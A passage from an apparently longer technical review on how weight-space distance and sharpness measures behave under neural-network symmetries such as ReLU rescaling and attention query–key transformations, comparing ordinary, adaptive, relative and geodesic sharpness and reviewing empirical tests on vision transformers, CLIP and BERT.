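$$d(g\theta,\, g\theta') = d(\theta,\, \theta')$$

Call it separately invariant if each network can undergo its own transformation:

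$$d(g\theta,\, h\theta') = d(\theta,\, \theta')$$

Separate invariance implies joint invariance, which is the case $h = g$. It also implies that the distance between equivalent networks is zero, since $d(\theta, g\theta)$ must equal $d(\theta, \theta)$.

In each column below, the function changes from $\max(0, x)$ to $1.1\max(0, x)$. The second column rescales both networks by the same factor of 100, and the third rescales only the updated one.

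| Measure | $(1, 1) \to (1, 1.1)$ | $(100, 0.01) \to (100, 0.011)$ | $(1, 1) \to (100, 0.011)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.1 | 0.001 | 99 |
| Maximum distance | 0.1 | 0.001 | 99 |
| Relative distance | 7.1% | 0.001% | 7,000% |
| Mean per-weight relative change | 5% | 5% | 5,000% |

Euclidean distance has neither property. The mean per-weight relative change is jointly invariant under rescaling, because rescaling multiplies a weight and its change by the same factor. It is not jointly invariant under the symmetries of attention heads, which mix weights together instead of scaling each one.

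Some symmetries, such as reordering neurons or applying a rotation, preserve the Euclidean distance between two networks' weights when applied to both networks in the same way. Reordering the neurons of only one network doesn't preserve it, so two copies of a network can look far apart if their neurons are in different orders.

Joint invariance matters when someone compares the sizes of updates to different models, or sets one limit on update size for all of them. Separate invariance matters when the two networks may have reached their weights by different routes, such as when one model's weights are rotated before quantization.

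### If nobody rescales the network

A developer might reply that nobody will multiply the weights by 100, and that the only question is what happens near the one set of weights that was tested. Kim's measurements partly support this, since the paired attention matrices in public checkpoints were already close to balanced.

Once we fix the starting weights and bound the size of the weight matrices, a finite constant does connect distance to output change. This is a Lipschitz bound. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, give the classical version for a plain, fully connected ReLU network:

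$$\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x) \rVert_1 \;\le\; (W\lVert x \rVert_\infty + 1)\, W L^2 R^{L-1}\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert_\infty$$

The left side adds up the absolute changes in the outputs. $W$ is the largest width of any layer, $L$ is the number of layers, $\lVert x \rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute input value, and $R$ is an upper limit on a norm of every weight matrix in both networks. The distance on the right is the largest change in any single weight.

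Consider a modest network with $W = 1{,}000$, $L = 10$, $R = 2$ and inputs no larger than 1. The constant is

$$1{,}001 \times 1{,}000 \times 100 \times 512 \approx 5 \times 10^{10}$$

Guaranteeing an output change below 0.1 requires that no weight move by more than about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. If $R$ limits the sum of absolute weights in each row, as in one of Gonon and colleagues' results, the average absolute weight in a row of 1,000 is at most 0.002. Near 0.002, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ apart, so the smallest change the computer could store in such a weight is about a hundred times larger than the permitted change.

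Gonon and colleagues also obtain a tighter constant, $\max(\lVert x \rVert_\infty, 1)\, L W^2 R^{L-1}$, by bounding products of weights along paths through the network. Here it is about $5 \times 10^9$, which allows a change of $2 \times 10^{-11}$, still too small for the computer to store. Even with $R = 1$, where the layers don't amplify anything, it would be $10^7$.

Real updates of ordinary size may still be harmless. The bound covers the worst case, in which every layer amplifies the change as much as $R$ allows and all the weights move in the most harmful combination. A bound computed for a particular network and set of inputs can be much tighter. The reply is right that a constant exists, but anyone who wants to rely on a distance limit has to find a usable constant.

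The choice of equivalent weights also affects the bound's constant, through $R$. On the one-neuron network, with $W = 1$, $L = 2$ and $x = 1$, the classical bound for adding 0.1 to $v$ is 0.88 at $(1, 1)$, where the output changes by 0.1, and 80 at $(100, 0.01)$, where it changes by 10. Gonon and colleagues show that the ratio of distance to output change has no upper limit over equivalent weights, so a bound of this form can overestimate the change by any factor. A limit of, say, 0.01 on weight changes can therefore allow different amounts of behavioral change in different models, or even in the same model written with equivalent weights.

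### Gradients don't point along symmetries

Another defense of weight distance is that ordinary training has no reason to move a network from $(1, 1)$ to $(100, 0.01)$. The loss is constant along a symmetry, so its gradient has no component in that direction. The proof is short. For every positive $a$, we have $L(au, v/a) = L(u, v)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and setting $a = 1$ gives

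$$u\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} - v\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 0$$

The left side is the dot product of the gradient with $(u, -v)$, the direction in which the weights start to move as $a$ increases from 1. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, prove the same result for any differentiable symmetry, including the scaling of normalized weights and the shifts before a softmax. Guerrero (2026), in *Directions That Don't Drift*, studied a small attention model whose queries and keys can rotate together, and measured the share of the gradient along that rotation. It was $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 for random matrices of the same shape.

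Gradient flow is the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as its steps become small. Along it, $u^2 - v^2$ never changes, because its rate of change is $-2$ times the expression above, which is zero. A network that starts at $(1, 1)$ keeps $u$ and $v$ equal and can't drift toward $(100, 0.01)$. Gradient flow also preserves the norm of normalized weights and, before a softmax, the sum of the weights that connect one feature to all the classes.

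This rules out small-step training moving far among equivalent weights, but steps of equal length can still change the function by different amounts. Suppose gradient flow doubles the function, from $\max(0, x)$ to $2\max(0, x)$. Starting from $(1, 1)$, the network ends at about $(1.41, 1.41)$, a distance of 0.59. Starting from $(100, 0.01)$, it ends at about $(100, 0.02)$, a distance of 0.01.

Actual training also departs from gradient flow. Fit the one-neuron network to a target $y$ at $x = 1$, with half the squared error as the loss, and let $\rho = uv - y$ be the error. One gradient step then has the following exact effect:

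$$u^2 - v^2 \;\to\; (1 - \eta^2\rho^2)\,(u^2 - v^2)$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and an error of 1, the imbalance shrinks by one part in 10,000, which is hardly noticeable. It can shrink much faster at the "edge of stability", where the largest curvature of the loss reaches $2/\eta$ and the weights begin to oscillate. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, study this same two-weight model, using an approximation that averages out the oscillations. They find that the oscillations pull the two weights toward balance, but that the pull can stop before the weights get there. At any stable endpoint with $uv = y$,

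$$\lvert u^2 - v^2 \rvert \le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta^2} - y^2}$$

For $\eta = 0.01$ and $y = 1$, the limit is about 200. The setting $(100, 0.01)$ has an imbalance of about 10,000, so gradient descent couldn't settle there at this learning rate. It could settle near $(14, 0.07)$, where a step of 0.1 in $v$ changes the output by 1.4, compared with 0.1 at $(1, 1)$. A large learning rate therefore limits the distortion in this model but doesn't remove it.

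Weight decay does push along symmetry directions. For the one-neuron network, its push is proportional to $-(u, v)$, which has a component along $(u, -v)$ unless $u$ and $v$ have equal magnitude. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes weight decay as the only restoring force along such directions.

The last layer of a classifier gives an example of weights changing without affecting behavior. In Kunin and colleagues' analysis, the sum of the weights from one feature to all the classes decays exponentially at a rate that depends only on the training settings. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.005, the sum shrinks by 0.05 percent per step and by about 63 percent over 2,000 steps. Softmax probabilities don't depend on this sum, so its decay adds to the weight distance but doesn't change behavior. When Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image classifier,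 on a set of small photographs, the measured curves matched the prediction almost perfectly.

For normalized weights, finite steps lengthen the weight vector and weight decay shortens it. Once the two balance, the same analysis predicts that the vector turns by about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians per step, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, that is about a quarter of a degree. In this simplified model, which ignores data sampling noise, $\eta$ and $\lambda$ alone determine how fast the weights turn.

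Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant, and the argument about gradients is much weaker for these optimizers. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so weights with very different gradients move by similar amounts. In the simplest version, every weight moves by exactly $\eta$, up or down. With a target of 2, both weights of $(100, 0.01)$ would increase by $\eta$, a step with a large component along $(u, -v)$. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) finds that a simplified Adam with very small steps preserves $|u| - |v|$ in the two-weight case, but finds no conserved quantity in its experiments on larger two-layer linear networks.

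Guerrero ran several optimizers on a small test problem and on the same problem in rotated coordinates. After 15 steps, once the rotation was undone, Adam's two results differed by up to 1.8, roughly the size of the weights. The two results from an optimizer that didn't scale each coordinate separately matched to 15 decimal places.

It is less clear how much this matters in large runs. Xiao and colleagues found that their optimizers' updates had a component along the weights, but that after the start of training this component had little direct effect on how far each step rotated the weights. They didn't rule out an indirect effect through growth in the weight norm.

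### Choosing a metric

Kristiadi and colleagues would object that the trouble comes from forgetting to convert the metric. Converting it does settle coordinate changes, but it leaves open which metric to start from, and their framework accepts any that assigns a positive length to every nonzero step. Three candidates for the one-neuron network give the squared length of a small step $(du, dv)$ as

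$$du^2 + dv^2, \qquad \left(\frac{du}{u}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{dv}{v}\right)^2, \qquad (v\,du + u\,dv)^2$$

The Euclidean metric $du^2 + dv^2$ has all the problems above. Under the metric built from proportional changes, the distance between two points is unchanged when both are rescaled in the same way. For example, $(1, 1) \to (1, 1.1)$ and $(100, 0.01) \to (100, 0.011)$ both have a length of about 0.095. But this metric also places $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ about 6.5 apart, even though they compute the same function.

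The expression $(v\,du + u\,dv)^2$ is the squared change in output at $x = 1$, to first order. It correctly assigns lengths of 0.1 and 10 to the two steps of 0.1 in $v$ from the beginning of this section. It is zero along the symmetry direction $(u, -v)$, so it fails Kristiadi and colleagues' condition for a metric. They point out that the Fisher metric, which measures small changes in a model's output probabilities, has the same defect in networks with more parameters than necessary. Practitioners usually get around this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, called damping, which makes every length positive, including that of a move between equivalent weights.

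When a network has continuous symmetries, no metric that assigns a positive length to every nonzero step can give distances that stay the same when either endpoint is replaced by equivalent weights, because it assigns a positive length even to steps that don't change the network's behavior. Dinh and colleagues had already noted that a metric derived from behavior must be singular for ReLU networks, meaning that it assigns zero length to some nonzero steps.

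### The smallest distance over all equivalent weights

The obvious repair is to search through all the equivalent versions of both networks and take the smallest distance between them:

$$d_{\min}(\theta, \theta') = \inf_{g,\,h} \lVert g\theta - h\theta' \rVert$$

The infimum ("inf") is the greatest number that none of these distances falls below. The result is separately invariant by construction. Gonon and colleagues mention this option but warn that it may be hard to compute.

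For some symmetries, minimizing the distance over equivalent weights solves the problem. A shallow tanh network without redundant neurons has only finitely many equivalent versions, which come from reordering neurons and flipping signs. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves that the minimized distance is then a genuine distance, which is zero only when the two networks are equivalent. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), which compares networks by their internal activity, proves this more generally for symmetries that preserve distance, such as reordering and rotation.

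Rescaling doesn't preserve distance, and here the repair collapses. Compare $\max(0, x)$ with $11\max(0, x)$, whose outputs at $x = 1$ differ by 10. For any positive $t$, the weights $(t, 1/t)$ compute the first function and $(t, 11/t)$ compute the second. The distance between them is

$$\frac{11}{t} - \frac{1}{t} = \frac{10}{t}$$

The distance is 0.01 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00001 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the minimized distance between two clearly different functions is zero. Even $\max(0, x)$ and $-\max(0, x)$ are at distance zero, since the weights $(t, 1/t)$ and $(t, -1/t)$ are $2/t$ apart.

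Adding neurons doesn't remove this problem. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, we can give every outgoing weight the size $t$ and shrink the incoming weights so that the function stays the same. As $t$ grows, the incoming weights approach zero. If two such networks have matching signs on their nonzero outgoing weights, the distance between their weights also approaches zero, whatever functions they compute.

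The collapse is consistent with the Lipschitz bound, because the constant grows as the distance shrinks. For $(t, 1/t)$ and $(t, 11/t)$ with a large $t$, $R = t$ and Gonon and colleagues' tighter constant is $2t$. Multiplying it by the distance $10/t$ gives 20 for every such $t$, which is above the true difference of 10. Minimizing the distance alone ignores the constant, so the result no longer bounds the difference.

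We could instead hold the tested network fixed and search only through equivalent versions of the updated one. This prevents the collapse but makes the distance depend on the starting weights again. The distance to the nearest version of $11\max(0, x)$ is about 3.28 from $(1, 1)$, but only 0.1 from $(100, 0.01)$.

We could also convert both networks to a standard form before comparing them. Gonon and colleagues rescale each hidden neuron so that its incoming weights have norm 1. The two functions then have weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 11)$, which are 10 apart. If we instead make $u$ and $v$ equal, we get $(1, 1)$ and about $(3.32, 3.32)$, which are 3.28 apart. Each distance is invariant under rescaling, but its value depends on the convention. Neither convention fixes the order of the neurons, so a copy of a network with its neurons shuffled is still a positive distance from the original.

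## Sharpness and its rescaling-invariant versions

Turning a distance between weights into a change in behavior requires a conversion factor. A Lipschitz constant is one, but it can be enormous because it has to cover the worst network of a given size. Sharpness is a conversion factor for one trained network on particular data, and measures how much the loss rises when the weights move by a given small amount. Like weight distance, ordinary sharpness can change when the weights are replaced by equivalent ones that compute the same function, and several groups have tried to build versions that give the same value for all of them.

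### From a weight change to a change in loss

The worst-case version looks for the most harmful perturbation $\delta$ within a radius $\rho$:

$$S^{\rho}_{\max}(\theta) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta)$$

The average-case version draws $\delta$ at random from a normal distribution instead. For a small radius, both depend on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so to second order

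$$L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H\, \delta \;\le\; \tfrac12\, \lambda_{\max}\, \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the curvature in the steepest direction. The average-case version uses the trace of $H$, the sum of all its eigenvalues. Many papers use $\lambda_{\max}$ or the trace as their definition of sharpness.

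Let the one-neuron network $f(x) = v\max(0, ux)$ have a single training example, $x = 1$ with target 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. For positive $u$, the loss is $\tfrac12(uv - 1)^2$, and every setting with $uv = 1$ is a minimum. The Hessian there is

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} v^2 & 1 \\ 1 & u^2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and $u^2 + v^2$. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 10,000 at $(100, 0.01)$, although both settings compute the same function. A step of 0.01 in the worst direction from $(1, 1)$ raises the loss by about 0.0001. A step of the same length from $(100, 0.01)$, again in the worst direction, doubles $v$, which doubles the output and raises the loss by 0.5.

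The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction $(u, -v)$, along which the equivalent weights lie. Dong and Cheng point out more generally that some flat directions of the loss in shallow networks come from how the weights represent the function rather than from the function itself.

The full expression $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ keeps the same value when the weights and the step are rescaled together. For example, the steps $(1, 1) \to (1, 1.1)$ and $(100, 0.01) \to (100, 0.011)$ change the function in the same way. The second step is 100 times shorter, but the curvature along it is 10,000 times larger, so the expression gives $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$ for the first and $\tfrac12 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.001^2 = 0.005$ for the second. Reporting only the curvature or only the step length would make these equivalent changes look different.

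Researchers usually report the curvature alone, because they want to predict generalization, meaning how well a network performs on data it wasn't trained on. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) argued that flat minima should generalize better. Weights in a flat region can be rounded without raising the loss much, so they have a short description, which leaves the network less room to memorize its training data. Another argument, a more geometric one, is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and the loss near a flat minimum stays low under a small shift. Keskar and colleagues (2017) found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test performance. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a popular training method, lowers the loss at the worst nearby point instead of at the current weights. To compare two trained networks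 by sharpness, however, we need a measure that means the same thing for both.

### How rescaling changes flatness

Dinh and colleagues showed that the usual definitions of flatness don't meet this requirement. Rescaling a hidden layer's incoming weights $\theta_1$ and outgoing weights $\theta_2$ leaves the loss unchanged, so $L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = L(a\theta_1, \theta_2/a)$. Differentiating this twice gives

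$$H(a\theta_1, \theta_2/a) = D\, H(\theta_1, \theta_2)\, D, \qquad D = \begin{bmatrix} a^{-1} I & 0 \\ 0 & a I \end{bmatrix}$$

Second derivatives with respect to incoming weights shrink by a factor of $a^2$, those with respect to outgoing weights grow by $a^2$, and the mixed ones stay the same. In the one-neuron network with $a = 100$, the diagonal entries of the Hessian, both originally 1, become 0.0001 and 10,000.

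The largest eigenvalue therefore has no upper limit over equivalent weights. At a minimum of the loss, no diagonal entry of the Hessian is negative, and unless the whole matrix is zero, at least one entry $\gamma$ is positive. Rescaling turns $\gamma$ into $\gamma/a^2$ if it belongs to an incoming weight and $a^2\gamma$ if it belongs to an outgoing one, so we can make it as large as we like by choosing a small enough $a$ in the first case or a large enough $a$ in the second. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, and the trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, so both grow without limit. Whenever one minimum generalizes better than another, the better one therefore has an equivalent version that is sharper than the worse one.

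Rescaling a deeper network can sharpen many directions at once, so the problem isn't limited to a few sharp directions in an otherwise wide valley. Dinh and colleagues divide the weights of every layer except the smallest by some $\beta > 1$, and multiply the smallest layer by whatever factor restores the function. If the Hessian has rank $r$ and the smallest layer has $n$ weights, this can make at least $r - n$ eigenvalues exceed any chosen value. For example, with a rank of 1,500 and a smallest layer of 100 weights, at least 1,400 directions can become arbitrarily sharp.

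Fixing the radius $\rho$ doesn't help either. We can rescale the network until the norm of its incoming weights equals $\rho$, so that one permitted step sets them all to zero and the network outputs a constant. In the one-neuron example, $(0.01, 100)$ is a minimum, but a step of 0.01 can set $u$ to zero and change the output from 1 to 0. Keskar and colleagues also used a version that searches for the worst perturbation only within a random subspace, and Dinh and colleagues couldn't construct the same failure for that version with ReLU networks.

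Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness as the size of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and nonzero weight matrices, this volume is infinite for every minimum. In the one-neuron network, the loss is below 0.005 wherever $uv$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which is a strip between two hyperbolas. Its area between $u = 1$ and $u = U$ is

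$$\int_1^U \frac{1.1 - 0.9}{u}\, du = 0.2 \ln U$$

and this grows without limit as $U$ does. The proof for larger networks copies a small low-loss box along the strip by rescaling. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling in one direction makes the copies ever larger. If the layers have equal numbers, all copies have the same volume, and there are infinitely many that don't overlap. Volume therefore can't distinguish a good minimum from a bad one, because it calls all of them infinitely flat.

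Rescaling can't make the one-neuron network arbitrarily flat, since $u^2 + v^2$ is never below 2 when $uv = 1$. There is no such limit for weights that feed a normalization step. Multiplying them by $c$ doesn't change the function, but it divides the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights by $c^2$, so the same function can look as sharp or as flat as we like.

Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness has no meaning until someone specifies the parametrization, though they don't deny that networks that generalized well had tended to be in flatter minima. They also warn against using the slope of the function with respect to its inputs instead, because preprocessing the inputs changes that slope too.

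### Scaling each perturbation to its weight

Keskar and colleagues had already allowed larger weights to move further, in proportion to each weight's magnitude plus one, but the added one kept their measure dependent on scale. Kwon and colleagues removed this dependence in *ASAM* (2021) with adaptive sharpness, which measures each weight's perturbation as a fraction of that weight. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, write the worst-case version as

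$$S^{\rho}_{\max}(\theta, |\theta|) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\; \max_{\lVert \delta \odot |\theta|^{-1} \rVert_p \le \rho} \; L_S(\theta + \delta) - L_S(\theta)$$

The expression $\delta \odot |\theta|^{-1}$ divides each entry of the perturbation by the absolute value of the corresponding weight, $p$ selects the norm, and $\mathbb{E}_S$ averages over small batches $S$ of training examples. With the maximum norm and $\rho = 0.1$, every weight may change by up to 10 percent.

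Invariance follows by substitution. Suppose a symmetry multiplies each weight $\theta_i$ by a number $c_i$. If we multiply the perturbation $\delta_i$ by the same $c_i$, its relative size doesn't change, and the perturbed network computes the same function as it did before rescaling. Searching over the allowed perturbations therefore covers the same set of functions before and after rescaling, and finds the same maximum loss.

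For a small radius at a minimum, adaptive sharpness is $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, whose entries are $H_{ij}\,|\theta_i|\,|\theta_j|$. In the one-neuron network this matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} u^2v^2 & |uv| \\ |uv| & u^2v^2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its largest eigenvalue is 2 at $(1, 1)$, at $(100, 0.01)$ and at every other setting with positive $u$ and $uv = 1$.

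Adaptive sharpness relates relative changes in the weights to changes in loss, so it works only with a distance that is also measured in relative units. For $(100, 0.01) \to (100, 0.011)$, the relative change is 0.1 and the adaptive sharpness is 2, so the estimated limit on the rise in loss is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.01$. The true rise is 0.005. Using a Euclidean step of 0.1 instead would give the same limit, but adding 0.1 to $v$ at $(100, 0.01)$ raises the output to 11 and the loss to 50. Relative changes also leave any weight that is exactly zero at zero, so adaptive sharpness does not measure the effect of updates that make such weights nonzero.

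Adaptive sharpness is invariant under every symmetry that multiplies individual weights by constants. These symmetries include rescaling ReLU neurons, rescaling the weights before a normalization layer, flipping signs in tanh networks, and multiplying an attention head's query weights by a factor while dividing its key weights by the same factor. Reordering neurons doesn't change adaptive sharpness either. Andriushchenko and colleagues also include rescaling across GELU, the smooth activation in many transformers, but this only approximately preserves the network's outputs. For an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84, but multiplying the input by 10 and dividing the output by 10 gives 1.00.

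### Why this fails for attention

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out in *Hide & Seek* that adaptive sharpness accounts for only a small part of the changes to an attention head's weights that leave its output the same. It doesn't account for changes that insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the query and key weights, which mix weights together.

The problem appears even in a head of size 2 that reads a single number. Its query weights are $q = (q_1, q_2)$, its key weights are $k = (k_1, k_2)$, and its score at an input of 1 is $q \cdot k$. The loss is half the squared error of this score against a target of 1. At a minimum of this loss, the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian is $\lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2$, and the corresponding eigenvalue for adaptive sharpness is $2(q_1^2k_1^2 + q_2^2k_2^2)$.

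| Query weights | Key weights | Score | Ordinary | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $(0.71, 0.71)$ | $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $(10, 3)$ | $(10, -33)$ | 1 | 1,298 | 39,602 |

The weights in all three rows compute the same function. Rotating the first row's weights by 45 degrees gives the second row's, which halves adaptive sharpness but leaves ordinary sharpness unchanged. In the third row, the score of 1 is the difference between two large products, $100 - 99$. Adaptive sharpness lets each of the four weights change by a fixed percentage, and a one percent change in the product of 100 is as large as the whole score. Dividing by the size of individual entries doesn't help when equivalent weights can have entries of almost any size.

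Ordinary sharpness is invariant under rotations of the weights, because a rotation preserves Euclidean length and the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Adaptive sharpness loses this invariance because it scales by entries.

Petzka and colleagues took a different route in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021). Their measure, relative flatness, looks at one layer at a time:

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,\,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'} \rangle \; \mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

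Here $w_s$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $s$, the brackets denote a dot product, and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights of neurons $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name, a larger relative flatness means a sharper minimum. In the one-neuron network, it equals $u^2 \times v^2 = 1$ for each layer, both at $(1, 1)$ and at $(100, 0.01)$. The measure comes from an analysis that splits the generalization gap (the difference between test and training error) into two parts. One part depends on how representative the training data are. The other depends on how robust the network is to changes in its internal features, and relative flatness approximates this second part.

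Da Silva and colleagues describe relative flatness as invariant under layer-wise and neuron-wise rescaling. It also stays the same if an invertible matrix mixes the layer's outputs and the next layer undoes the mixing, because the dot products and the traces change in opposite ways. This holds for the query, key and value matrices of an attention head too. However, rescaling individual input features can change relative flatness even when the network's function stays the same. Suppose one neuron reads two features, both equal to 1, with weights of 1. With half the squared error as the loss, $\kappa = 2 \times 2 = 4$. If we multiply the first feature by 10 and divide its weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but $\kappa$ becomes $1.01 \times 101$, or about 102. Relative flatness also does not measure changes in any other layer.

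### The tests of 2023

Kwon and colleagues reported that adaptive sharpness tracked generalization better than ordinary sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that the evidence came from small image datasets, and tested the claim on larger models and on transformers, focusing on adaptive sharpness with the maximum norm. They measured the relationship between sharpness and test error across models with Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is 1 if the sharper model in every pair has the higher test error, $-1$ if it always has the lower error, and 0 if the pairs split evenly. If flatter models generalize better, $\tau$ should be clearly positive.

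They first measured the sharpness of 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The models' test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 percent, and the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. One version of the measure clearly separated the models trained with dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of the network during training, from those trained without them. But the two groups didn't differ correspondingly in test error.

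Andriushchenko and colleagues next tested 72 models based on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. These were the base model and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen training settings. Adaptive sharpness didn't identify the models with the lowest ImageNet error. On altered test sets, such as sketches and artistic renderings, the flatter models consistently did worse. The researchers connect this to the learning rate. A high learning rate tended to go with lower sharpness, but it also changed more of the features that CLIP had learned from its much larger dataset, and those features helped on unusual images.

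The third group was 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned on MNLI. The task in MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed. They scored almost the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS, a test set with misleading sentence pairs. Their error on one part of HANS ranged from 45 to 95 percent. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

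These results left open whether transformers, large datasets or incomplete training were the cause. To find out, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and kept only the models with at most 1 percent training error. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness, which differed in the norm, in whether they used the average or the worst case, and in whether the perturbations were adaptive. They also varied whether the class scores were normalized. If a classifier already fits its training data, multiplying all its scores by a constant above 1 can lower its loss and its sharpness. This makes the classifier more confident but doesn't change the labels it predicts. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation across classes removes this effect.

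Among the ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), sharpness correlated well with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or $-0.36$, depending on the definition of sharpness. For the vision transformers, it was $-0.68$ under one definition, and models whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error.

A much simpler model, the diagonal linear network, suggests why no single definition works. It multiplies two weights for each input feature, $\beta_i = u_i v_i$, and predicts $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest $|\beta_i|$. Both are invariant under rescaling, but they can disagree about which network is flatter. Both equal 3 for $\beta = (3, 0, 0)$, but for $(1.5,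 1.5, 1.5)$ the sum rises to 4.5 and the maximum falls to 1.5. The sum is a good guide when only a few features matter in the data, and the maximum is a good guide when many do. In 200 such networks trained on data with few relevant features, the best measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

These results are evidence against sharpness as a predictor of generalization in the settings tested. Sharpness can still be used to estimate how much a weight change $\delta$ changes the training loss, since the change at a minimum is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to second order, regardless of how the network performs on new data.

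### Geodesic sharpness

Da Silva and colleagues replied that adaptive sharpness may have failed on transformers because it does not account for most of their symmetries. They proposed removing the symmetries before measuring sharpness, by treating all equivalent weight settings as a single point. In the one-neuron network, every setting with positive $u$ and $uv = 1$ becomes the point 1, every setting with positive $u$ and $uv = 2$ becomes the point 2, and the plane of weights collapses to a line. Mathematicians call the result a quotient space.

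Measuring distance on the quotient space requires a metric on the original weights that gives equivalent steps the same length. Da Silva and colleagues use two. For the one-neuron network, one reduces to the metric of proportional changes from the previous section, and the other, which they call the mixed metric, reduces to

$$v^2\,du^2 + u^2\,dv^2$$ A step along the symmetry, such as $(u, -v)$, doesn't move the network in the quotient space, so they allow only steps perpendicular to it under the chosen metric. In the one-neuron network, such a step changes both weights by the same proportion.

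From there the network follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in a space whose metric varies from point to point. If $\xi$ is the initial step and $\gamma_\xi(1)$ is the point that the geodesic reaches after one unit of time, geodesic sharpness is

$$S^{\rho}_{\max}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_S \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert_\theta \le \rho} \; L_S(\gamma_\xi(1)) - L_S(\theta)$$

Under the proportional metric, a step that changes both weights by a proportion $B$ moves $(u, v)$ to $(u e^{B}, v e^{B})$. To first order in $B$, this is $(u(1 + B), v(1 + B))$, a straight-line move scaled to each weight. Adaptive sharpness uses these straight-line moves, so it is the first-order approximation of geodesic sharpness. With $\rho = 0.1$, the worst rise in loss is 0.0107 along straight lines and 0.0115 along geodesics, at both $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$. For small radii, both rises are close to $\rho^2$,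 which corresponds to the eigenvalue of 2.

More than one metric respects the symmetry, as da Silva and colleagues acknowledge, and the choice affects the measured sharpness. If the target is 10 and $uv = 10$, the rise in loss for a small radius $\rho$ is about $100\rho^2$ under the proportional metric and still $\rho^2$ under the mixed one.

For query weights $W_Q$ and key weights $W_K$, the proportional metric becomes

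$$\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(W_Q^\top W_Q)^{-1}\, dW_Q^\top dW_Q\right] + \mathrm{tr}\!\left[(W_K^\top W_K)^{-1}\, dW_K^\top dW_K\right]$$

If an invertible matrix $G$ multiplies both $W_Q$ and its change $dW_Q$, the factors of $G$ cancel inside the trace. The formula requires full-rank matrices, which trained weights may not have, so da Silva and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. They know of no exact formula for the geodesics in this case, so they approximate them with the first two terms of the expansion. In a transformer, they apply this method to the attention matrices and use adaptive sharpness for the other layers. The table shows which symmetries leave each measure unchanged, ignoring these approximations.

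| Symmetry | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, as applied to transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescaling ReLU neurons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scale of normalized weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invertible matrices in attention heads | Rotations only | Scaling of coordinates only | Yes |
| Rotating the residual stream | Yes | No | No |
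| Adding a vector to all rows before a softmax | Yes | No | No |

Neither CLIP nor BERT uses rotary position encoding. For models that do, the method would need to use their smaller set of query–key symmetries. Otherwise it would leave out steps that affect the outputs.

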